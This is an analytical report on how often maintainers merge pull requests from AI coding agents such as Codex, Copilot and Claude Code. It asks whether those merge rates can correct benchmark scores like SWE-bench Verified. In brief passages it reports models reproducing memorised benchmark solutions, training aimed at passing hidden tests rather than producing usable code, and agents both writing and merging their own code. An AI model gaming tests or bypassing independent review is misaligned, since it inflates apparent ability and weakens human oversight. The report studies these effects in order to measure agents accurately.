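# Merge rates of pull requests written by AI coding agents, and whether they can correct benchmark scores

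## Pull requests, coding agents and benchmarks graded by tests

A pull request (PR) is a proposed set of changes to the code in a software project's repository, which stores the project's files and their history. Maintainers, the people who decide what enters the repository, can merge the changes into it or close the request without merging. Many open-source projects do this on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone can read a public project's pull requests, including the changed lines, the comments on them and the outcome.

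Since 2025, many pull requests have come from AI coding agents, which take an instruction in plain language, then edit files and run commands on their own until the change is finished. An agent PR is a pull request in which such an agent wrote most of the code, regardless of whose account opened it. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a public dashboard covering pull requests opened since 15 May 2025, lists more than two million from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that are merged, has become a common measure of how well these agents do in real projects. Whether it can also correct agents' benchmark scores depends on how pull requests come about and what benchmarks grade.

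### The life of an agent pull request

GitHub's own agent, Copilot, is a convenient example because it does most of its work in public view. A developer assigns it an issue (a bug report or feature request). The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the repository, finds the relevant code and edits it on a branch, a separate line of the project's history that leaves the main version untouched. GitHub said at the agent's launch in 2025 that Copilot saves its edits to a draft pull request as it works and keeps the description up to date. GitHub's *Draft pull requests* (2019) introduced drafts to let developers signal unfinished work. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it ready for review. Researchers can therefore count a Copilot pull request of this kind before anyone knows whether the attempt will succeed.

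Next, continuous integration (CI) runs automatic builds, tests and style checks on the pull request. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so by default these checks wait until a person approves them, because CI jobs may have access to a project's passwords and other secrets. GitHub has added a setting that lets administrators skip this approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). CI is the part of the process most like a benchmark's grading, but one difference is that a contributor can usually read the project's tests and try again after a failure.

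When the agent finishes, it asks the developer for a review. The reviewer can leave comments, which the agent responds to with further changes. Reviewers can also add their own commits (saved sets of edits) directly to the agent's branch, according to GitHub's user guide *Review output from Copilot*. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) models the life of a Copilot PR as one autonomous phase followed by zero or more rounds of human feedback. A merged agent PR may therefore contain the agent's first attempt unchanged, or its fourth attempt plus some repairs by hand, and the merge rate counts either one as a success.

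Some repositories require an approving review before a merge, and the developer who asked Copilot for the change cannot give it. Until recently, another person had to. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's review count towards the required number of approvals. In projects that have turned it on, a recorded approval no longer proves that a second person read the code.

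The pull request is then merged, closed without merging, or left open. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of agent PRs. Of the 33,600 they began with, 4,000 had no recorded merge or closure. That share was 42% for Copilot and 4% for Codex. Merge rates change considerably depending on how analysts treat these cases. LogicStar leaves out open pull requests because it considers them either still under review or forgotten, and so neither successes nor failures. By its figures, people merged 77% of the Copilot PRs that were no longer open, but 62% of all the PRs Copilot opened.

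It also matters who merges a pull request. A self-merge is a merge by the same account that opened the pull request, which is common on single-developer projects but unusual where review rules are strict. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that self-merges made up 77.5% of merged agent PRs in AIDev, against 57.6% of merged human ones. They warn that independent oversight may suffer if an AI agent both writes and merges its code. That seems to have been rare, at least in 2025, since Chung and Hassan found that automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1% of pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Cursor. In most self-merges, a developer probably instructed the agent, opened the pull request under their own name and then merged it. GitHub does not record how much of the code that developer read. When an automated account did the merge, the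 log shows the account but not who decided to merge.

Some projects keep agents out, so they are missing from the data on merge rates. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, a 2026 review of how developers are responding to agents, covers 44 documents that took a position on pull requests. Twelve of them favoured restricting who may submit, and seven of the twelve were policies that projects had already adopted. The compiler project LLVM, for example, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The projects that remain in the data are presumably more willing to accept an agent's work.

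### When a person first sees the work

The main agents of 2025 differed in whether a person first looked at the finished change before the pull request existed, as with Codex, or after, as with Copilot. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that works on each task in an isolated environment for 1 to 30 minutes and commits its changes there. The user then reads the result and the test logs, and can ask for revisions, open a pull request or copy the changes to their own machine. If the user drops the change, no trace of it reaches GitHub.

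Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and each produce 60 good changes and 40 bad ones. The first opens a pull request for every attempt, and maintainers merge the 60 good ones, for a merge rate of 60%. The second shows its work to the user first, and the user discards 30 of the bad changes. It opens 70 pull requests and maintainers merge the 60 good ones, so its merge rate is 86%, even though the two agents are equally capable. LogicStar cites this difference in human approval as a reason to be very cautious about using merge rates to measure agent quality. In its table, people merged 93% of closed Codex PRs and 77% of closed Copilot PRs. The table doesn't show how much of that gap comes from users screening changes before a pull request is opened, and how much comes from the code or the kind of project.

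Devin resembled Copilot in this respect. Cognition, the company that makes it, says Devin creates the pull request and human engineers review it before deciding whether to merge. Cursor's background agents seem to have worked the same way, though the evidence is weaker. In *Codex Cloud not able to create automatic PRs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Codex lacked the automatic pull requests Cursor offered.

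Google's Jules is closer to Codex. According to Google's *Reviewing code changes*, the user approves a plan, can inspect the changed lines, and then clicks to publish either a branch or a pull request. Jules is listed as the creator if it publishes the pull request, but the user is listed if they open it from the branch. The account name on a pull request therefore doesn't reliably show who wrote the code.

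Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, can involve the developer even earlier. In Manual mode, it stops for permission before most edits and commands, so the developer may have seen every change as it happened. On several subscription plans, Anthropic now starts sessions in a different mode, where a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

These differences make the data easy to misread. Chung and Hassan classed at least 96% of pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Cursor as started by an agent, and at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code as started by a human. They identified the starter by the account behind the first commit, so a change written entirely by Codex would count as human-started if that commit carried the user's name. They also found that 76.5% of the Codex pull requests went straight from initial development to a merge or closure with no recorded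 review, compared with 34.6% for Cursor. Some of the checking probably took place inside Codex before the pull request existed, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't show that nobody checked the work.

The products also change. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that Copilot can now work on a branch without opening a pull request, and the user can read all the changes before deciding whether to open one. Copilot's users can therefore discard bad attempts privately, as Codex users could from the start. If Copilot's merge rate is higher in late 2026 than in 2025, the cause could be this filtering as well as better code.

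### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Benchmarks for coding agents measure something narrower. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the human-written code changes that originally resolved it, called the golden patch. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce its own patch.

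OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The patched code is run against two groups of tests that the agent can't see. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The agent solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems solved.

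Nothing else about the patch affects the score. A maintainer could object if it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's naming conventions or makes the next change harder. The benchmark also has no reviewer, so the agent never has to explain a decision or respond to a request for changes. The lack of review can hurt the agent as well as help it, because a patch that fails one hidden test counts as a failure, while a maintainer might have pointed out the mistake and merged a corrected version.

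The tests have turned out to be unreliable. OpenAI built the Verified set in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older collection, with three experts checking each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026 it reported on a second check of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest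 of the set.

The second fault that OpenAI found raises scores. The 12 projects are public, and AI developers train their models on public code, including the fixes. OpenAI probed three models, from itself, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce golden patches or exact details of the problem statements for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training data about a later release of the software. The best scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. It stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes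 its own runs of the benchmark, now labels it flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, as before, while others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the source material, because people wrote the original issues and pull requests for each other, often over long exchanges, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. Such tests can be a poor way to judge a different solution to the same problem.

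### Why forecasters want a conversion

Someone forecasting the automation of software work needs to know what share of real tasks an agent could complete well enough for a team to use the result. Benchmark scores are useful for this because developers publish them for new models and they can be compared over time, but a patch that passes the tests may still be one that no maintainer would accept. The simplest correction is to multiply the score by a discount factor that accounts for everything the tests miss. If an agent scores 80% and maintainers would accept only half of its passing patches, the corrected score is 40%. The same correction could apply to forecasts built on time horizons, which track the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Merge rates look like a ready source for the discount because they record very large numbers of decisions on real projects. In *The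 Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, the paper that introduced AIDev, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found that people accepted agent PRs less often than human ones and took this as evidence of "a stark gap between benchmark performance and real-world trust and utility". The question is whether forecasters can estimate the size of the discount from merge rates and research on review, rejection and what later happens to merged code.

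## What a merge rate must satisfy to correct a benchmark score

The argument for correcting benchmark scores with merge rates goes back to the first AIDev paper. Li and colleagues noted that the best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved more than 70% of the problems. In repositories with more than 500 GitHub stars, people had merged between about a third and two thirds of agent PRs, depending on the agent. Because of this gap, they questioned the "ecological validity" of current evaluations, meaning how well test results carry over to everyday conditions.

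These two findings show that benchmarks overstate usefulness only if two premises hold. The scores and the merge rates must describe similar agents doing similar work, and a merge must mean that the code was good enough to use and a closure that it was not. A forecaster who accepts both premises can use the gap to discount later scores. If an agent scores 70% and people merge 49% of its pull requests, the discount factor is 0.7, and the forecaster would expect a later model that scores 90% to produce usable code 63% of the time. Li and colleagues did not calculate such a discount. They presented the shortfall only as an early result, since many of the agents had been public for only about two months.

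### What merge rates offer

Merge rates have advantages over benchmark scores. Somebody wanted each task done, and the people who merge a change have to deal with its consequences. Their decisions can take into account maintainability, style and the project's needs. Li and colleagues point out that these are central to whether a team adopts a change, and the hidden tests ignore them. The work is also more varied than a set of Python projects. TypeScript was the most common main language in the popular repositories Li and colleagues studied.

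New tasks arrive constantly, so a model is less likely to have seen the solution in training. LogicStar updates its counts every hour. Li and colleagues propose using such data for a "living leaderboard" that would rank agents by acceptance rates, review times and code quality. The samples are also large. The first release of AIDev contained 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories. Even in the subset of 7,122 from popular repositories, the random error in an overall merge rate is only about one percentage point, compared with about four for a score on 500 benchmark problems. However, more data does not reduce errors that bias every observation in the same direction.

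*Measurement Without Validity*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI agents, describes criterion validity as a test of whether a score correlates with an outside measure of what it is supposed to capture. Merge rates are a natural choice for that outside measure, but using them to discount a benchmark score requires more than correlation. If screening raised every agent's merge rate by half, the rates could still rank the agents correctly, but every discount calculated from them would be wrong.

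### Two meanings of the discount

"Discount" can refer to two quantities. The field ratio is an agent's merge rate on GitHub divided by its benchmark score, and anyone can calculate it from published figures. The conditional merge rate is the probability that a maintainer would merge a patch that passes the benchmark's tests. Measuring it requires maintainers willing to review benchmark patches. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, recruited four for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

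Suppose that maintainers review all of an agent's attempts at 100 benchmark tasks. The agent passes the tests on 70, and the maintainers would merge half of those, or 35. They would also merge 6 of the 30 patches that fail. That makes 41 mergeable patches, so the ratio of merge rate to score is 41/70, or 0.59, while the conditional merge rate is 0.50. In general:

field ratio = conditional merge rate + (mergeable share of failing patches) × (1 − score) / score

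The two quantities are equal only if no failing patch is mergeable. METR asked maintainers to review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue, or 3.7%. At a score of 70%, that error rate adds less than 0.02 to the field ratio. It could add more on benchmarks with many of the overly strict tests that OpenAI has criticised.

The field ratio is redundant for the agent that supplied the figures, since multiplying that agent's score by it gives back the merge rate. Its only use is to predict the results of other models, and it can mislead even if maintainers never change their standards. Suppose the next model passes the tests on 90 tasks and the other proportions stay the same. Maintainers would merge 45 of the passing patches and 2 of the failing ones, for a total of 47%, whereas multiplying the new score by the old ratio of 0.59 gives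 53%.

Agents on GitHub are not attempting the benchmark's tasks, so more assumptions are necessary. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list threats to applying a result elsewhere but rarely state the assumptions that would justify doing so. For the field ratio to estimate the conditional merge rate, the tasks and models must match those behind the benchmark score, and nobody must screen changes before opening a pull request or repair them before the merge. The merge decision must also depend on the code, and analysts must know the merge rate for comparable human work. If one of these conditions fails, the estimated discount factor may be too high, which lowers the benchmark score too little, or too low, which lowers it too much.

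### Matching tasks and models

A change in the mix of tasks can alone change the field ratio. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of an agent's documentation changes and 50% of its bug fixes, and the agent scores 75% on a benchmark of bug fixes. If documentation makes up 20% of its pull requests, its merge rate is 58% and the field ratio is 0.77. If documentation makes up 60%, the merge rate is 74% and the ratio is 0.99, which barely lowers the benchmark score. For bug fixes alone, the ratio is 0.67 in both cases. Easy work that the benchmark lacks makes the estimate too high, and hard work that it lacks makes the estimate too low.

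Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests in the popular repositories that Li and colleagues studied, compared with 7.8% of human ones, and people merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. SWE-bench Verified can't include pure documentation work, because hidden tests have to confirm every fix. Its fixes are also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in METR's sample. If agents make larger changes in real projects, that lowers the estimate.

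Pearl and Bareinboim show how to adjust for such differences. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. They weight the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population. An analyst could do the same with merge rates, weighting the rate for each type of task by that type's share of the benchmark, or of the work a forecast covers.

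The calculation is valid only if the rate for each type is the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the problem by replacing age with language skill. People with the same skill may differ in age between the two cities, so if the treatment's effect depends on age, weighting by skill can give the wrong answer. "Bug fix" may be a similar label, since it covers both a one-line correction in a personal project and the repair of a subtle fault in a scientific library.

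If the merge rate and the benchmark score come from different models, the field ratio can be too high or too low. Li and colleagues compared the top of a leaderboard with five commercial products, which may not have used the same models or settings. If the products were weaker than the leaderboard systems, the ratio is too low. It is also too low if a forecaster divides merge rates from 2025 by the benchmark scores of newer models.

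Pooling agents distorts merge rates further, because the combined rate depends on which agent opened the most pull requests. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AIDev pull requests whose commit messages name a co-author, usually a human, with those that name none. Across five agents, people merged 53.8% of all opened pull requests with a co-author and 79.8% of those without one. But for four of the five agents, pull requests with a co-author were merged more often, although for two of those four the difference was small enough to be chance. The pooled rates reverse this pattern because Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely named a co-author. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) reports a similar gap, also distorted by the mix of agents, in more than twice as many pull requests. Yu and colleagues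 advise against reporting merge rates pooled across agents.

A discount that is correct for one generation of models may leave the next generation's scores too high. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a comparable problem with cholesterol, which is easier to measure than heart disease. Once researchers accept it as a stand-in for the disease, drug companies look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the earlier trial no longer gives the drug's effect without adjustment. Passing hidden tests is a similar stand-in for writing mergeable code. Developers who train models to pass such tests may raise scores faster than they raise the share of patches that maintainers would accept.

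### Screening and repair

Screening raises the estimate. The two equally capable agents in the earlier example had merge rates of 60% and 86% because one agent's user discarded most of its failures before submitting pull requests. If both agents score 75% on a benchmark, their field ratios are 0.80 and 1.14. The second ratio can't be a conditional merge rate because a probability can't be greater than 1.

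Most screening would be harder to spot. An agent that succeeds in 86 of 100 attempts has a merge rate of 86% if its user submits everything. An agent that succeeds in only 30 also reaches 86% if its user discards 65 of the 70 failures. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, where the data for an evaluation come from the same system of decisions that researchers want to assess. Here, maintainers judge only the changes that users chose to submit.

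A higher merge rate doesn't show that a developer was more selective about which pull requests to open. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes a similar problem in police searches, using two hypothetical groups of drivers. In one, each driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and in the other, either 1% or 50%. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of the first group and 50% of the second, even though they use the same threshold for both. In the same way, two developers with identical standards for opening a pull request can have different merge rates because the quality of their agents' work varies in different ways.

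Knowing the number of attempts would help. If 60 merges came from 100 attempts, at least 60% of the attempts were mergeable, and the share is higher only if the user discarded some mergeable ones. But researchers can't count the attempts for agents such as Codex.

Counting unfinished drafts lowers the merge rate. Yu and colleagues found 528 Copilot pull requests without a co-author, more than half of them marked as work in progress. Leaving out the marked ones raised the merge rate from 6.2% to 13.3% of those opened. A draft should count as a failed attempt if the agent got stuck, as it would on a benchmark, but it should be left out if the user lost interest, because then nobody judged the code.

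Counting PRs that were repaired before merging also raises the estimate. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent PRs by hand and found visible reviewer involvement in 15.4%. In half of these the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. If the same share applied to 60 merges out of 100, about 51 would have gone through without visible help. The conditional merge rate concerns a single attempt, and METR stresses that the agents in its study had no chance to respond to feedback, while human developers usually do. A forecaster interested in agents working with human colleagues might still reasonably count all 60.

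### Decisions that depend on more than the code

Maintainers close pull requests for many reasons that have nothing to do with an agent's ability, so the merge rate is too low an estimate of that ability. Peralta and colleagues classed only 35.7% of 353 rejections as clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as duplicate or abandoned work, and the rest had no visible explanation. If 40 of 100 pull requests are rejected, and about 12 of those rejections are for workflow reasons, excluding those 12 raises the merge rate from 60% to 68%.

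Maintainers can also merge a pull request for reasons other than its code. Studies were explaining merges by the author's standing before coding agents existed, according to the review of earlier research in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). When a trusted developer submits an agent's work, that standing may help weak code get merged, which makes the estimate too high, while a newcomer's good code may meet more resistance. Some maintainers may hardly read the changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of merged bug fixes by agents, concludes that a merge, even a quick one, is not a reliable sign of code quality. If a maintainer merges everything from certain colleagues, the merge rate for their agents contains no information about the code.

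The last condition is a human merge rate for comparison. Maintainers reject human work too, so treating every unmerged agent PR as an error in the benchmark makes the corrected score too low. METR showed maintainers 47 human-written golden patches without saying where they came from. The maintainers accepted 68%, although their projects had merged all of them months or years earlier. METR therefore divides agents' acceptance rates by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Benchmark scores don't need this adjustment because golden patches pass all the tests.

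This correction can change the result of the 2025 argument. Li and colleagues put the human merge rate at about 77% of pull requests opened. Dividing Codex's 64% by that rate gives 83%, which is above the benchmark score of 70%. However, the human pull requests have to be comparable to the agent's. The 83% is still too low if the human pull requests were easier or came from more trusted authors, and too high if they were harder.

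### When several conditions fail

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a plausible discount doesn't show that the conditions hold. Suppose an agent scores 75% on a benchmark and 45 of its 100 attempts at real tasks are mergeable. The correct ratio of mergeable rate to benchmark score is then 0.60. The agent's user discards 25 of the failures and opens 75 pull requests. If maintainers merged all 45 mergeable ones, the ratio calculated from the merge rate would be 0.80. If they close 10 of those as duplicates, the merge rate falls to 35 out of 75 and the ratio to 0.62. This is close to 0.60 only because the two errors happen to offset each other, and a change in how many failures the user discards could make it wrong again.

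Separating the errors requires measurements at intermediate stages. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a trial of language models as medical assistants. The models identified the right condition in 95% of benchmark cases. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients rather than doctors wrote the questions, to 64% when the exchange ran over several turns, and to 34% when real users had to act on the advice. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which researchers relax the assumptions. Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could address the first two drops, about half of the gap, but that the last requires data on what people do. Having only a benchmark score and a merge rate is like having the 95% and the 34% without the intermediate figures.

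## Large counts of agent pull requests on GitHub

Published merge rates for the same agent can differ by almost 40 percentage points. Copilot's is 38.2% in the first release of AIDev and 77.4% on LogicStar's dashboard. Both figures are correct, but the two sources cover different repositories and periods, and they treat open pull requests differently. Before calculating a merge rate, researchers have to identify which pull requests an agent wrote.

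### How researchers find agent pull requests

Li and colleagues built AIDev by running one GitHub search for each agent. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they searched for the branch prefixes these agents normally use, which are `codex/`, `copilot/` and `cursor/`. Devin has its own GitHub account, so they collected the pull requests it had opened. For Claude Code, they searched for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which the agent adds to its work. Searching only by account name would have missed Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which act under the developer's own account, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains.

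Each of these signals misses some work. If a Codex user copies the changes to their own machine and submits them from a branch with another name, the pull request lacks the prefix. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) searched for Google's Jules by its account, which leaves out pull requests that users open themselves from a branch Jules has published. They also note that users can turn off Claude Code's signature. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the instruction files that projects write for agents, warns that searching for signatures misses some AI-assisted work because not every tool or project includes one.

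A signal can also misattribute a person's work to an agent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excludes Codex because a "codex" label gives no systematic way to identify what the agent contributed to a fix.

Counting commits instead of pull requests gives a very different mix of agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. By late 2025 it held 850,157 commits with some trace of Claude Code, but a search for the agent's account alone found only 3.3% of them. AIDev's release from the same year has 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code and 814,522 from Codex, while the commit archive has only 843 commits from Codex. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this contrast to how people use the two agents. Codex's work usually arrives through pull requests that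 maintainers squash, or combine into a single commit, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code often commits directly, without a pull request.

Direct commits never receive a merge decision, so merge rates can't cover them. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that AIDev misses 79% of the repositories where their own search found Claude Code activity during the same months. Devin's direct commits are also more often bug fixes (46%, against 27% of its pull requests with a recognisable task label) and less often new features (21%, against 45%). Devin's merge rate therefore gives bug fixes, which SWE-bench Verified tests, less weight than they have in its overall activity.

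Undetected agent work ends up in the human comparison group. Popescu and colleagues built their human group by removing pull requests that came from automated accounts or had traces of a dozen known agents. Code that a developer generated with an agent and submitted without any marker stayed in. The human merge rates in all these datasets therefore include an unknown share of unmarked agent work.

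### The main datasets

The first release of AIDev covers 456,535 agent pull requests opened up to 22 June 2025. Codex accounts for 90% of them, although it had launched only about five weeks earlier. Li and colleagues calculated merge rates only for repositories with at least 500 stars, which left 7,122 agent pull requests, or 1.6% of the total. For comparison, they sampled 6,628 human pull requests from the same repositories.

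*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger release of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, collected up to 1 August 2025. It also lowers the star threshold to 100, which gives a subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories, with their reviews, comments and code changes. Many later studies use this subset. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calculates merge rates for all of it, while *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the 7,156 pull requests that were closed, came from projects with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than their creator.

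The dataset has grown again, though slowly. According to *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a May 2026 update changed only the metadata and added no pull requests after July 2025. The copy used in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, downloaded on 30 August 2026, extends to October 2025. Its curated table has 71,677 pull requests from 6,673 repositories, including some by Jules. This is the newest academic count, but when it was published in November 2026, its most recent pull requests were already more than a year old.

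Popescu and colleagues, most of them at TU Delft and UC Davis, included repositories with any number of GitHub stars. They sampled pull requests from June to August 2025, when Codex alone opened about 1.1 million. To keep Codex from dominating the sample, they capped the daily number from each busy agent and spread the sample over all hours of the day. They took every pull request from Jules and Devin, which were less active. The resulting dataset has 111,969 pull requests, with 20,910 from humans and between 14,000 and 21,000 from each of five agents.

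LogicStar also includes repositories of any size and counts all pull requests opened since 15 May 2025, including nearly 21 million by humans. But its coverage isn't complete. The dashboard lists 17,009 pull requests from Claude Code, fewer than the 19,148 that Popescu and colleagues sampled from just three months of the same period, so the two projects must identify Claude Code's pull requests differently.

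In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) took AIDev's list of Python repositories with more than 100 stars and downloaded every pull request closed between the agents' release and 20 November 2025. They collected 220,612 pull requests from 489 repositories, including 9,428 by agents. About 85% of the human pull requests were merged. This is one of the better baselines available because the sample is large and comes from the same projects as the agents' pull requests.

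These are the merge rates, in per cent, with those for Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and the last row calculated from published counts:

| Source and repositories | Opened up to | Share of | Codex | Copilot | Claude Code | Cursor | Devin | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: AIDev, 500+ stars | June 2025 | all opened | 65.3 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 48.9 | 76.8 |
| Ehsani and colleagues: AIDev, over 100 stars | July 2025 | all opened | 82.6 | 43.0 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 53.8 | – |
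| Pinna and colleagues: same data, filtered | July 2025 | closed | 77.9 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 61.6 | – |
| *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*: AIDev, curated table | October 2025 | all opened | 82.9 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 55.1 | – |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: Python, over 100 stars | November 2025 | closed | 90.0 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 37.8 | about 85 |
| LogicStar: any repository | running total | closed | 93.4 | 77.4 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
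| LogicStar: any repository | running total | all opened | 86.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 71.6 |

Popescu and colleagues found that people merged a larger share of pull requests from Claude Code and Codex than from humans, and a smaller share from Copilot and Devin. LogicStar's rates for all opened pull requests show the same pattern for those four agents, but in the first AIDev paper every agent had a lower merge rate than humans. The truth of the popular claim that maintainers accept agents' work less often than people's therefore depends on which repositories researchers look at.

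Some of the rates are also based on few pull requests. The first AIDev release has only 101 from Claude Code in popular repositories, so random error could move the 52.5% merge rate by about ten points in either direction. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison across 157 open-source projects, which accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of human ones.

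### Open pull requests and the denominator

Part of the spread is arithmetic. When Li and colleagues collected their data, people had merged 38.2% of the Copilot pull requests in popular repositories and closed another 32.1% without merging. The remaining 29.7% were still open. As a share of closed pull requests, Copilot's merge rate is

38.2 / (38.2 + 32.1) = 54%.

Excluding open pull requests raises the human merge rate only from 76.8% to 83%, because just 7.1% of the human pull requests were open. This shrinks the gap between Copilot and humans from 39 points to 28, although the underlying data are the same. It also changes the ranking of agents, because Devin's merge rate is well above Copilot's among all pull requests (48.9% to 38.2%) but slightly below it among closed ones (50% to 54%).

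(The paper is not quite consistent about the underlying figures. In a comparison by type of task, it gives Copilot 35% and Codex 64%, slightly below the rates in its table of turnaround times.)

Both denominators are defensible. Popescu and colleagues divide by all pull requests because an open one may mean the agent failed to solve the problem and still took up developers' effort. This is closer to how a benchmark works, since an unfinished attempt scores zero. LogicStar's view that open pull requests are neither successes nor failures makes more sense when the data are recent. Copilot's coding agent had been available for about five weeks at the first AIDev cut-off, so some of its open pull requests were probably still waiting for a decision.

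Copilot's final merge rate would be 38% if maintainers merged none of its open pull requests and 68% if they merged all of them. The 54% figure is correct only if the open pull requests are merged at the same rate as the closed ones. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, where 8.3% of pull requests were still open, suggests observing every pull request for the same length of time, which would reduce this uncertainty.

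Some agents still have many open pull requests in data that cover a longer period. On LogicStar's dashboard, which goes back to May 2025, 34% of Cursor's pull requests are open, compared with 19% of Copilot's, 11% of human developers' and 7% of Codex's. Cursor's merge rate is 83.7% of closed pull requests, which is higher than the human rate, but 55.0% of all those opened, which is far lower.

### Where agents open pull requests

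Popescu and colleagues found that 75.3% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars. The share was about the same for Jules, 59.6% for Copilot and 51.7% for Claude Code, compared with 40.5% for humans. Only 2.4% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with at least 100 stars, compared with 25.0% of human ones. The share is similar in AIDev's second release, where 2.7% of Codex's pull requests pass the 100-star threshold.

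Studies that only include repositories with at least 100 stars therefore exclude about 97% of Codex's pull requests. This makes sense for forecasters who want to know what independent maintainers would accept. Popescu and colleagues suggest that agents are spreading pull requests to personal and small projects, whereas people traditionally used them to collaborate on popular ones. Self-merges are common in personal projects, where contributors don't need to satisfy anyone else.

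Agents' merge rates seem to be lower in popular repositories, but the evidence is mixed. LogicStar reports that agents' rates tend to drop significantly as popularity rises, while human rates are more stable. Popescu and colleagues divided repositories into three groups by stars and found a less regular pattern. Merge rates for humans, Copilot and Devin were highest in the middle group. Codex's were roughly the same in all three, and Jules's fell only in the most popular group. In that group, Copilot's merge rate was about 27 percentage points lower than humans'.

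The groups in that comparison differ less than their names suggest. Popescu and colleagues set the boundaries so that each group held a third of the human pull requests, and only 36.8% of those were in repositories with ten or more stars. The "high" group must therefore start at little more than ten stars. It mixes small projects with famous ones, so it can't show what happens at AIDev's thresholds of 100 and 500 stars.

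The comparison is clearer for Jules, because two sources report its merges as a share of all opened pull requests. The rate is 86.6% on LogicStar's dashboard and 58.1% in AIDev's curated table, although the AIDev figure comes from only 487 pull requests.

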